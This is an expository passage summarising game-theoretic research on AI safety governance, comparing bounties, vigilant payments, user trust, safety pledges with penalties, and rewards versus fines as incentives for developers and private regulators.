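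This judgement depends on how the model defines social welfare. In the basic version, welfare is the developers' combined profits, and a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. In one illustration, language models have a 50 percent risk of disaster and unsafe developers are four times as fast as safe ones. Unsafe development is then desirable by the model's measure, because at that speed safety is collectively better only if the risk is above 75 percent. Few people outside the industry would accept that conclusion if the disaster could hurt them. When Bova adds harm to outsiders equal to 20 percent of the benefit of having the technology sooner, vigilant payments improve welfare much more.

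The same issue affects the comparison with a government agency that has the same detection rate. The agency deters all unsafe development in the problem range, while private regulators deter only part of it. Bova still prefers private regulators if the level of risk is uncertain, because they stop investing in care when it doesn't deter anyone, whereas the agency keeps punishing developers even when the risk is low. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, this continued punishment is an advantage.

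Bova also warns against combining the two payments. Making 20 percent of the incentive a bounty destabilised the market, although 10 percent did little damage. If the total was still 1.2, a 20 percent bounty would leave a vigilant payment of 0.96, which no longer covers the cost of care, while a 10 percent bounty would leave 1.08, which still does. By the same arithmetic, a government could safely add a bounty on top of a full vigilant payment.

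Three further problems matter for frontier AI:

- With only 10 developers instead of 50, vigilant payments work less well because imitation becomes more erratic.
- The government has to discover the unsafe developers that regulators missed. If it learns of only a quarter of a careless regulator's failures, that regulator keeps three-quarters of its payments, and the payment must exceed 4 instead of 1 to make care worthwhile.
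- A developer that stands to win a huge prize may offer its regulator more for approval than the government offers for care.

Bounties also tempt private regulators to exaggerate or invent problems. Bova distinguishes them from the "bug bounties" that many technology companies pay to researchers who find flaws in their software. A company offers these voluntarily and usually faces no punishment for what the researchers find. If a regulator started to punish companies for the results, bug bounties would have the same weakness.

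### When developers can't see how careful a regulator is

The case against bounties relies on developers knowing which regulators are careful. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, study a model in which users decide whether to adopt AI and developers can't adjust their behaviour to the regulator they face.

A bounty has more effect in this model. When many developers are unsafe, regulators start enforcing the rules to collect bounties. Developers then become safer, enforcement becomes unprofitable, and unsafe development returns. In one example, enforcement costs 0.5 and catching an unsafe developer earns a regulator 1.5 after the cost of punishing it. As long as users keep adopting AI, the equations imply that on average a third of developers are unsafe over a full cycle (0.5/1.5). Raising the net bounty to 5 would cut this to a tenth. A larger bounty can therefore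 help if developers can't tell in advance who will inspect them carefully, but it can't eliminate unsafe development, because regulators stop enforcing when there are too few unsafe developers to cover the cost.

Users can break the cycle by adopting AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. Suppose a regulator receives 4 when users adopt AI, perhaps from a tax on sales. If users trust every regulator, one that enforces the rules at a cost of 0.5 keeps 3.5, and one that doesn't keeps 4. If users trust only effective regulators, the one that doesn't enforce the rules gets nothing, so user trust works like a vigilant payment.

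This stops working if enforcement costs 5, because even an effective regulator would lose money. Cautious users may then go without AI that would have benefited them. This is a realistic concern because frontier models are expensive to test. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own testing capacity and subsidise promising private evaluators.

Other researchers have extended these models. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the users, developers and regulators. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose how often to check its system. It finds that unsafe strategies can persist or even dominate if enforcement is weak. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*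 (2026), lists open questions, including how public scandals change developers' incentives.

### Pledges with penalties

Developers could also agree among themselves to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such pledges to the race model. Before a race, each developer decides whether to pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. If a developer then breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. A developer that never pledged faces no penalty, however unsafe it is.

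Who pledges depends on how dangerous the technology is:

- At low risk, most developers don't pledge and are unsafe, which is best for the group in this model.
- At intermediate risk, most pledge, keep their promise and punish rivals that break theirs. They are unsafe against rivals that refuse to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage.
- At high risk, most are safe without pledging, because disaster is so likely that they don't need a promise to deter them.

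Developers that stay out may therefore be either the least safe or the safest, and an observer can't tell which without knowing how risky the technology is. If punishing a rival is costly and has little effect, some developers also pledge and then cheat.

Unlike a general penalty for unsafe development, a penalty for broken pledges doesn't require anyone to know the risk in advance. When the risk is low, a general penalty suppresses useful risk-taking, while developers can avoid the penalty for broken pledges by not pledging. But this freedom is dangerous if a disaster would hurt people outside the race, because developers have no reason to consider them when deciding whether to pledge. The results don't apply directly to pledges without penalties, such as the White House accord.

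### When rewards are safer than fines

Han and colleagues (2020) compare penalties with rewards in the same race. Safe developers can slow an unsafe rival, for example by refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

When safe development would be collectively better but unsafe development still prevails, penalties usually reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. Penalties can help even if the punisher loses as much speed as its target, whereas a reward helps only if it adds more speed than the giver loses. For example, if a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe partner's, developers that give rewards can spread at the expense of unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44 percent. Without rewards, the threshold for safe developers is 78 percent. But developers that accept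 rewards without giving any do even better, so developers that give rewards remain rare.

Strong penalties discourage useful risk-taking when the risk is low, but rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and penalties the stronger choice when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft. The same reasoning could apply to government rewards and fines, though the study models only actions by competitors. As with pledges, the advice depends on who would suffer in a disaster, because too little deterrence may be much worse than too much if the victims are outsiders.

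### Developers with a fixed level of risk

In all these models, developers choose how to behave and have no fixed type, so the results concern hidden action more than adverse selection. The ranking of bounties and vigilant payments can change if some developers are risky no matter who regulates them.

The earlier group of 80 safe and 20 risky developers has an expected 12 problems that inspectors could find. Suppose the government assigns developers to regulators at random, careful regulators catch 60 percent of these problems, careless regulators catch none, and care costs 1 per developer. If all regulators are careful, they catch 7.2 problems on average and miss 4.8.

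Care costs regulators 100 in total and earns them 7.2 bounties, so each bounty must be at least 13.9 to make care worthwhile. A vigilant payment for each developer must also be at least 13.9, because care saves regulators from losing 7.2 payments. The government would spend about 100 on bounties, compared with about 1,320 on vigilant payments, which would mostly be for developers with no problems. If oversight doesn't change how developers behave, the bounty is much cheaper.

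The result reverses if developers choose their regulators and all the risky developers pick careless ones. Careful regulators then have only safe clients, 5 percent of which have problems, so a bounty has to be at least 33.3 to cover the cost of care. A vigilant payment needs to be only about 2.6, because careless regulators lose it for 40 percent of their clients and careful ones for 2 percent.

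Risky developers might pay careless regulators extra to stay in business. With a vigilant payment of 5, a careful regulator earns 3.9 per client and a careless one earns 3. An extra fee of 0.9 from each risky developer would cancel the advantage of being careful.
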